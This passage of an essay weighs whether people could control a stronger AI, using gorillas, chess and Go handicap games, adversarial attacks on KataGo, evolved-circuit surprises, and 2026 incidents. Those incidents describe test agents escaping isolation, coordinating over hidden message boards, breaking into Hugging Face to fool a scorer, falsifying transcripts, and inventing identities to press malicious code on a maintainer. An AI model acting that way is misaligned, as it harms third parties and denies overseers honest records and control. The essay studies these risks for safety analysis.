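People may have been deadly to large animals long before they had guns or mines. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many of the largest mammals outside Africa died out, including most mammoths and the giant ground sloths of the Americas. Some researchers blame hunters, because many species had survived earlier changes in climate but disappeared after people arrived. Others blame the changing climate at the end of the last ice age, and point out that for most of the lost species, archaeologists have found few sites where people killed them.

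If hunters drove mammoths and other large animals to extinction, humans had great power over them well before farming, with fairly simple tools. But the hunters need not have outwitted the mammoths or even noticed that they were wiping them out, because a species that has one calf every few years can die out over centuries if hunters kill slightly more each year than the herd can replace.

The eastern gorilla, one of the two gorilla species, has two subspecies, one declining and one recovering. According to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), the number of Grauer's gorillas in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo has fallen by roughly 60% in about twenty years, to fewer than 7,000. Mountain gorillas fell below 620 in the 1980s but now number more than 1,000. Western gorillas, the other species, are far more numerous but also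 declining.

The latest full total for mountain gorillas is 1,063, from counts in 2015 and 2018. Of these, 459 live in Uganda's Bwindi forest, according to allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking*, and the rest in the Virunga Mountains. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says preliminary results from a new census show a further increase, but he gives no figure.

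Senckenberg lists mining, the spread of farms, insecurity and disease among the threats to gorillas. The people responsible need not want gorillas to die. Farmers clear forest because they need fields, and miners dig where the minerals are. Tourists and rangers can infect gorillas with respiratory illnesses by coming too close, although tourists also help pay for the gorillas' protection. Even if a gorilla understood the mining industry perfectly, it could not stop a mine.

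Humans also kill gorillas deliberately, by hunting them. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) names poaching, along with habitat loss and armed conflict, as a cause of the decline in Grauer's gorillas. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) also cited illegal hunting when it listed the eastern gorilla as critically endangered in 2016, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Eastern gorilla now critically endangered, new report says*. But a poacher needs little cunning, because a gorilla has no defence against a rifle.

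Some of the hunting harms gorillas by accident, when they step into snares that people set for antelope. Gorillas can sometimes dismantle these snares. In 2012, staff of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund in Rwanda watched two young gorillas take one apart a few days after another snare had killed an infant in their group. The gorillas had apparently learned to recognise that danger, but they could do nothing comparable about a new road or a virus.

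So the gorillas' history is good evidence that a stronger species can do terrible harm while pursuing other goals, but much weaker evidence that it wins through strategies the weaker species cannot foresee. Gorillas cannot foresee most of what people do, but people would usually have the same power over them even if gorillas could.

Mountain gorillas recovered through deliberate human effort. Fortune (2018) reports that the IUCN credited veterinary treatment and anti-poaching patrols. Governments also cooperated across borders, and communities near the forests now receive a share of the money from gorilla tourism, which gives them a reason to want gorillas nearby. Protection has also helped some Grauer's gorillas. Senckenberg reports that their numbers have stayed fairly stable in the community-managed Oku and Nkuba reserves, despite the surrounding turmoil.

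These gains depend on people continuing their conservation work. According to the assessment that Senckenberg describes, if conservation stopped, Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly and mountain gorillas could quickly lose the gains they have made.

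## What games show about playing against a much stronger opponent

Nobody has been in a conflict with a superintelligence, but people have been losing to machines at chess since 1997 and at the board game Go since 2016. Games leave exact records, so researchers can measure how much more skilled one player is and how much that advantage affects the results.

### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

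E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, D is zero and E is one half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is a tenth, so E is 1/1.1, or about 91%. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is a hundredth, so E is 1/1.01, or about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's score to the weaker player's by ten.

Magnus Carlsen holds the record rating in slow chess, 2882. A good club player rated 2082 could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against him, perhaps by drawing two.

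The formula requires no knowledge of chess, so someone who couldn't name one good move could still use it to predict the score. It therefore quantifies Vingean uncertainty, as in the example of Deep Blue and RandomBlue. But it works only for players who already have ratings, which come from many games against other rated players.

### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought that playing there so early gave the opponent too much territory along the side.

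Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone picking one at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play it. Strong players had been taught by their training to avoid the move and had not simply overlooked it.

AlphaGo could estimate how likely a human was to play the move because its developers had first trained it on thousands of games between experts. The one in ten thousand was therefore an estimate of that likelihood, not of how good the move was. Google DeepMind describes two neural networks, one that suggests moves and another that predicts the winner. After training on the expert games, the program improved by playing against versions of itself.

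One of the English-language commentators called AlphaGo's move 37 very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that after the initial shock, commentators used words like "beautiful" and "creative". Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked together with the 18 that AlphaGo had already played.

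Fan had an advantage over other spectators, since he had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had then helped its developers. Even so, he needed only ten seconds to make sense of move 37, so it was unlike the sketch of the air conditioner. As with Deep Blue's moves, only the details were unforeseen. Professionals have since copied other ideas from Go programs, such as invading a corner very early, which teachers used to discourage.

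Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his 2016 Go match against the program AlphaGo. On move 78 of the fourth, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo had given this move about a one in ten thousand chance of being played. It replied badly, and its estimated chance of winning did not fall sharply until about move 87. Lee won that game but lost the match 4–1. He later attributed the win to a bug, because the right reply would have defeated his move. A weaker player can therefore surprise a stronger one, but Lee won that way only once in five games.

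### Starting without a queen

AlphaGo and Lee started level. In an odds game of chess, the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, so the result shows how much material makes up for a difference in skill. Several versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that uses a neural network, play odds games on the website Lichess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), runs them on his home computers.

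The time limit matters a lot. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that the human has three minutes for the whole game and gains two seconds per move. The two rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Aleksandr Lenderman's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Kaufman gave the others in a forum discussion with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

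| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 min | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess at this speed | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
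| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |

Caruana is a much stronger chess player than Benjamin, but he scored half a point in nine games against Leela, and Benjamin won his match against it. The main difference was that Benjamin had an hour for each game. Leela took between one and two seconds per move. Kaufman's team has improved Leela since Benjamin's match in January 2025, and Kaufman now thinks a grandmaster with that much time would need a rating of about 2600 to break even at knight odds, where Leela starts without one of its knights.

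The Elo formula can also estimate a rating from a score, which allows a more careful comparison of the rook results. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points and its opponents scored 9. That ratio corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or 155 points. Adding this to the opponents' average rating of 2166 gives Leela a rating of 2321 for the event. The same calculation gives 2909 for its fast games against top grandmasters.

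The difference is nearly 600 points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 97%. The handicap was the same and Leela played quickly in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from the extra time the humans had to think. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Kaufman notes that people normally play about 500 points better in slow games than in fast ones, even without a handicap.

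Larger handicaps help less than players expect. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight, and then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help more.

The latest results come from a March 2026 challenge in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player and no extra time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose rating in fast chess is over 2700, came out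 ahead, by 20 points to 14. He had prepared by playing many one-minute games against the version of Leela that starts without a queen.

### How Leela wins from a lost position

Someone who starts with an extra rook should win with correct play, so Leela can win only if the human makes mistakes. Ordinary chess programs are badly suited to winning this way because they assume that the opponent will find the best replies. If every line loses against those replies, the programs have little basis for choosing the line that a human would find hardest.

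*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how a player can exploit an opponent's habits. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing against somebody who nearly always picks rock. To profit from that habit, the player must choose paper more often and risk the opponent noticing.

Leela takes a similar risk when it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. According to a comment on *some data from leelapieceodds*, its developers trained it against Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate human players. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied Leela's games, writes that keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to give up more pawns to do so.

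In Jerusalem, nobody whose accuracy was below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, measured by comparing their moves with those of the program Stockfish. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. Most of the losses came from complicated tactics, which players of that level can usually see if they have enough time. The losing players understood the kind of danger they were in, but could not check every threat before their time or concentration ran out.

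In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that fast games prove nothing because players can too easily overlook something obvious. He wanted games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

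The slow games support Whittington's point that speed accounts for much of Leela's success. But he overstates it, because titled players with 90 minutes and an extra rook still scored only 5.5 points out of 17 in Jerusalem.

Nearly all these figures come from Kaufman, who wants to attract interest in the programs, but anyone can replay the games on Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also warns that the statistics for larger handicaps are probably biased in Leela's favour.

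The weaker side can make the game simpler. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes how he beat Komodo, another strong program, which started without a knight. In the last game he blocked the centre with pawns, which left Komodo with no tactics, and slowly forced checkmate on move 85. In July 2025, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 replied to Kaufman by posting three draws against Leela at rook odds. He made the games even simpler by closing the position with pawns and moving his king back and forth between two squares, in one game for most of its 125 moves.

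These draws are less impressive than they look, because Leela usually lets a game end by repetition while it is still far behind, when a draw is a good result for it. But they do show that avoiding a loss can be much easier than winning.

### An amateur strategy that beats KataGo

Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they cannot describe three players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Many people assumed such circles would be rare among very strong players of a game like Go, because a program that beats everyone else should have few weaknesses left.

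*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, called an adversary, that was trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

The adversary started with random settings and played a very large number of games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from them. When it planned ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game to a strong version, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

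The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points under the rules in use. Trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass in such positions, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring.

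| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move. When it examined over two thousand times as many, it lost to the adversary less often but still lost most games. Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player that loses to human amateurs.

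Wang and colleagues report that human experts also learned the strategy well enough to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help during the game. People had not found the programs' weakness by themselves, but once a computer search revealed it, they could understand and exploit it.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another adversary, trained against an updated KataGo, won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new adversary used a bigger, oblong ring. The extra training seems to have made attacks harder and perhaps left fewer that work, but it did not remove the underlying problem.

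The attacks on KataGo are good evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. But relying on such a weakness in a conflict would be a mistake, because the researchers had advantages that someone facing an unfamiliar machine for the first time would lack. They could practise as often as they liked against a copy that never changed, and their strongest attacks used up to 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo.

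A machine could also look for human weaknesses in the same way. Leela's training against imitations of human players is a mild example.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

When a program has knowledge of a game that people lack, people may be able to learn it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

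AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished positions where AlphaZero followed a particular idea from positions where it did not, and they called each such pattern a concept. A concept did not need to have a name, and it could combine several ideas that chess books treat separately, such as giving up a pawn now to restrict a bishop much later.

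The researchers kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions to choose the right moves in positions it hadn't seen. It was new if it captured something in AlphaZero's games that was largely absent from human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero chose in such positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that humans do not yet have but could grasp.

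The result supports Deutsch's view that people can learn whatever a machine has learned, but only for some of AlphaZero's concepts. The researchers had already discarded concepts that they could not teach to another program, and people might find those much harder or even impossible to learn. Four grandmasters are also a very small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions.

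A person can learn some of a machine's ideas and still be unable to compete with it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the grandmasters could now beat AlphaZero, and coaching did not enable the debaters in Hackenburg's experiments to beat the AI. The grandmasters also had researchers who could inspect AlphaZero's network and choose good examples for them, and an opponent with something to hide would not provide such lessons.

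### From the board to the world

People would start a conflict with AI far ahead, because they own the power stations, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess program Stockfish assumes an equal start. A better comparison is an odds game, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces or less time. With enough extra material and time to think, people beat programs that would easily beat them from an equal start, which makes the outcome of a conflict with AI less certain than the Stockfish comparison suggests.

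We can't work out from chess how much of an advantage people would need against advanced AI. Kaufman estimates that a missing rook is worth about four times as much as a particular missing pawn, and a missing queen about eight times as much. He can make such estimates because Leela's odds versions have played more than a million games. Nobody has a comparable record for working out how many power stations would offset a given advantage in planning.

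The importance of thinking time seems more likely to carry over to real conflicts. Leela does best when people have to decide quickly, and the AI that beat the debaters also relied on speed, so people would have a better chance if they could slow a conflict down. In chess the organiser sets the clock, as Kaufman did when he gave Leela's opponents an extra second per move, but in a real conflict each side would try to set the pace.

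Outside a game, either side could change the rules. Chess players have to accept how the pieces move, but a company that is losing customers can lobby for a law against its competitor. In a contest between people and an AI, people could disconnect the AI's computer, and the AI could pay somebody to move the computer to another building. AlphaGo could only make legal Go moves, so its record provides little evidence about how often a very capable machine would find a type of action that nobody had considered.

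Chess and Go players can also see the whole board and know they are playing. People in a conflict with AI might have neither advantage, and the machines in Karnofsky's scenario would try to hide what they were doing until they were ready. But hidden information doesn't protect people from a stronger player. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a form of poker in which neither player can see the other's cards.

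People and machines could both benefit from cooperating, whereas in chess one player's gain is always the other's loss. If people and machines came into conflict, people would only need to keep control of their own future, not defeat the machines. The amateur who locked the board against Leela achieved something similar by getting a draw. But a draw by repetition ends a game of chess, while a machine that failed to take control could later try something else.

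## What AI systems have already done that their makers did not foresee

Arbital's story about a noughts-and-crosses machine that turns its own transistors into a radio has a real precedent. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. One high-scoring circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of generating its own signal, and the scoring program counted this as oscillating. Bird and Layzell wrote that the algorithm had "led to the construction of a radio", as quoted in FoAM's *adaptive machines*.

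The radio was a kind of result that Bird and Layzell had not foreseen. They had not given the circuit an aerial or any other sensor, and checking the wiring for ordinary faults would not have prevented it. Afterwards they could tell what the circuit was doing, but they had more trouble explaining some circuits that did what they had asked. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes their remark that it had "proved difficult to clarify" exactly how those worked. A surprising result can therefore be easier to explain than an expected one.

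### Surprise without intelligence

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who use evolutionary algorithms for stories about results that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

In one case, a team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after it was damaged. Their program looked for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the program found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows in simulation. The researchers understood the solution as soon as they watched the video, much as Fan Hui soon made sense of AlphaGo's move 37.

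Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. He then disabled some parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but the circuit worked less well. It depended on a subtle electromagnetic effect between the parts, as well as on quirks of that particular chip and the temperature of the lab. Lehman and colleagues think a human designer would not have considered using such an effect, and probably would not have known how.

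Thompson's case comes closest of these to strong uncontainability, because he could see the complete circuit and still misjudged what some of its parts did. But he was missing facts about one chip, not a law of nature, and he found his mistake with a simple experiment.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held level for a while, then rose again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, and so avoided deletion.

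Ofria varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each family line and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked without Ofria having to guess how the organisms would next evade the test, because it measured the increase in copying speed that he wanted to prevent.

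Many of the other anecdotes are about programs that scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

| What earned a good score | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Moving quickly over simulated ground | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Producing output that matched a target file | A program that deleted the target file |
| Staying within a limit on processor time | Programs that slept forever |
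| Stopping an aircraft without straining it | Forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero |
| Winning at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |

An evolutionary algorithm has no foresight and no knowledge of what it is designing. It finds strange solutions because it tries very many designs without assumptions about which are worth trying. So, as Arbital also argued, these cases cannot show that a program is more intelligent than its makers.

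These examples also cannot show how common such surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues picked what they call the "greatest hits". Readers may also underrate the surprises. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency, once you know what happened, to think it was more predictable than it was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

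Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, so an agent given one of them could pass only by cheating. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents that were looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software. On 8 July one of them set up a message board there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four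 private collections of code.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with more safeguards.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. By METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

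METR's account is more convincing for most of the attacking agents, because it explains why they kept going when they already had the answers. Some agents may still have been looking for solutions, especially early on. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

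The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Hundreds of them had broken into another company to fool a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. If so, they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The agents were skilled at hacking, but this mistake shows that they were not superintelligent.

### Who was surprised

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a similar message board, but those on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared software service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the next day agents had a new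 message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled such incidents did not yet know about the message boards or understand their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and the next day its staff found evidence that their agents might be the attackers.

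OpenAI's staff had already seen agents communicate without permission and get past the barriers around them, so the company failed to foresee only the attack's new route and its target.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knew before she began investigating that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she was still "very wrong about".

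- She had expected a few agents, not hundreds working together.
- She had suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were a misunderstanding.
- She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers.
- She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn something.
- She had not expected agents to put so much effort into falsifying the records of what they had done.

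Cotra has studied the risks of advanced AI for years, so her mistakes are better evidence of a real surprise than an ordinary reader's would be. One commenter on her article was not surprised and wanted to know why. But the commenter admitted to being out of touch with the technical details and cited no earlier prediction, so hindsight bias could explain the comment.

Other people had foreseen some of what surprised Cotra, at least in general terms. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could coordinate by writing to one another, and in this attack hundreds of agents with separate tasks did so without being asked. But the agents all came from one company, so the attack provides little evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

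Two of the agents' habits were easier to explain afterwards than to predict. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and thinks this is how they learned to look for other agents when the tool was unavailable. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by forbidden means.

### How well investigators understood the attack

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they could read only a small part themselves. For the rest they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

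These AI assistants made mistakes. One described an agent's attempt to get a misleadingly labelled change into Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

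METR did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at about the start of 12 July, or why they tried to falsify the record of their actions but not the reasoning that would have given them away. OpenAI had also limited which events the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the first message boards in May and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

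Even so, METR could say who organised much of the work, when the attack began and what most of the agents were trying to do. It could do this because OpenAI had kept detailed records and the agents had written their plans in words that people could mostly follow.

### Fake identities on the open internet

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had been testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

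Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. Most of the 19 came from a single long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they should not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind.

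AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

AISI did not expect the agents to use the internet to target real people, and was surprised by the extent and severity of what they did. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI's surprise is harder to dismiss than that of a company trying to release a product, because testing for dangerous behaviour is its job.

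AISI can explain part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent conclude that no permitted solution existed, much as impossible tasks had led OpenAI's agents to cheat. But in other runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of the test.

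### In detail or in kind

There is a good case that the incidents of 2026 were surprising only in their details. AI systems had been cheating on tests for decades, including a program that deleted its target file. Ofria's organisms had evolved to behave differently when they were being tested, and in 2018 Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to look for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking choices in an experiment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

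OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a long-standing problem, but attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company has an interest in calling the events rare. Its own analysis found that both cheating and attempts to get around restrictions had become more common during the research model's training, so a combination of the two was becoming more likely. OpenAI has better evidence for rarity from running the same test with the instructions and software that its customers use, which made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems.

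A warning can be correct but too general to help, which is the main difficulty with this case. "The agents will find ways to cheat" covers everything from sleeping forever to hacking another company. OpenAI and AISI both knew the warning, but the people who set up their tests had prepared for milder cheating. These agents surprised specialists despite misunderstanding how their own test worked, so specialists will probably have more trouble with agents that make fewer mistakes.

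Precautions against known dangers worked in AISI's case, where a careful human reviewer was enough to keep the malicious code out. They would probably have worked at OpenAI too if the company had applied them fully. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the shared software service from the agents' environment, which it could have done on 5 July. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, but security staff expect such flaws and can limit the damage by putting several independent barriers in an attacker's way.

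Both incidents were of a foreseeable kind, because familiar precautions could have stopped them. The agents' willingness to risk their own scores for one another comes closest to being an exception, because a developer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own task would not have guarded against it. But genuine isolation would have stopped the agents whether or not they were selfish.

After a surprise in kind, investigators might find that every barrier had held, no password had leaked and nobody had been tricked, but that the agents had still got the data out. To prevent a repeat, they would first have to discover an effect that no security engineer had considered. The evolved radio was a small, harmless surprise of this kind, at least to the people who ran the experiment. Thompson's circuit arguably was too, but both relied on physics that was already well known.

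An incident can also lead people to expect others of the same kind, so that only the method of a later one surprises them. Cotra now thinks that within about six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorised operation running in secret inside an AI company. If that happens, she will have foreseen the kind of event, though perhaps not the method.

The lack of clear examples from 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can classify only the incidents they notice. OpenAI and AISI found their incidents through alarms for unusual activity, which security staff had set up to catch familiar signs of trouble. A strategy nobody had thought of might not produce those signs. AISI has since begun reviewing its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

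## Whether people can control what they cannot predict

People choose what an AI system learns from, which of its answers to reward, how to test it and whether to let anyone use it. If it behaves badly in a test, its developers can retrain it or abandon it. Gorillas never had this kind of control over what humans learned or which humans had children, and Carlsmith counts this among the differences between the two cases.

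Training gives developers less control than the word "design" suggests, though. An engineer who designs a bridge decides how thick each girder will be, whereas the developers of a language model choose a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers so that the model's answers score better. They don't write an aim into those numbers, and they can't reliably identify one by inspecting them afterwards. Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess concepts, but this falls far short of a full account of what a system is trying to achieve.

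Different aims can also produce the same scores. A shop might pay its assistants a bonus for every form on which a customer reports being satisfied. One assistant likes helping people and another wants the money. As long as both have to serve customers well to get the forms, both look excellent to the manager. The difference shows when the second assistant finds a pile of blank forms and fills them in himself.

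An AI system's aims may turn out right, but good scores are limited evidence that they have, particularly if the system will later have options it never had in training.

### Unknown actions and known outcomes

A visitor who takes a taxi from a foreign airport can't predict the turns, but she expects to reach her hotel. She assumes that the driver knows the city and wants to take her to the hotel. If he plans to rob her instead, his knowledge of the back streets makes things worse for her.

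Vingean uncertainty therefore reassures only people who know the agent's goal and are content with it, as Deep Blue's programmers were. Being able to predict the outcome does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect a superintelligence to want something that people don't.

People can know an agent's goal and still fail to rule out unwanted ways of reaching it. A visitor who asks a driver to take her to her hotel would be unhappy if he drove on the pavement, although she never told him to stay off it. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A more capable agent has more ways to reach the same goal, and its instructions will fail to mention more of them.

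People can sometimes manage without knowing the other party's aim. A man who suspects his accountant can still use her work if he is able to check every figure and does so before he signs, even if he can't predict what she will write or tell whether she is honest.

### Finding an answer and checking it

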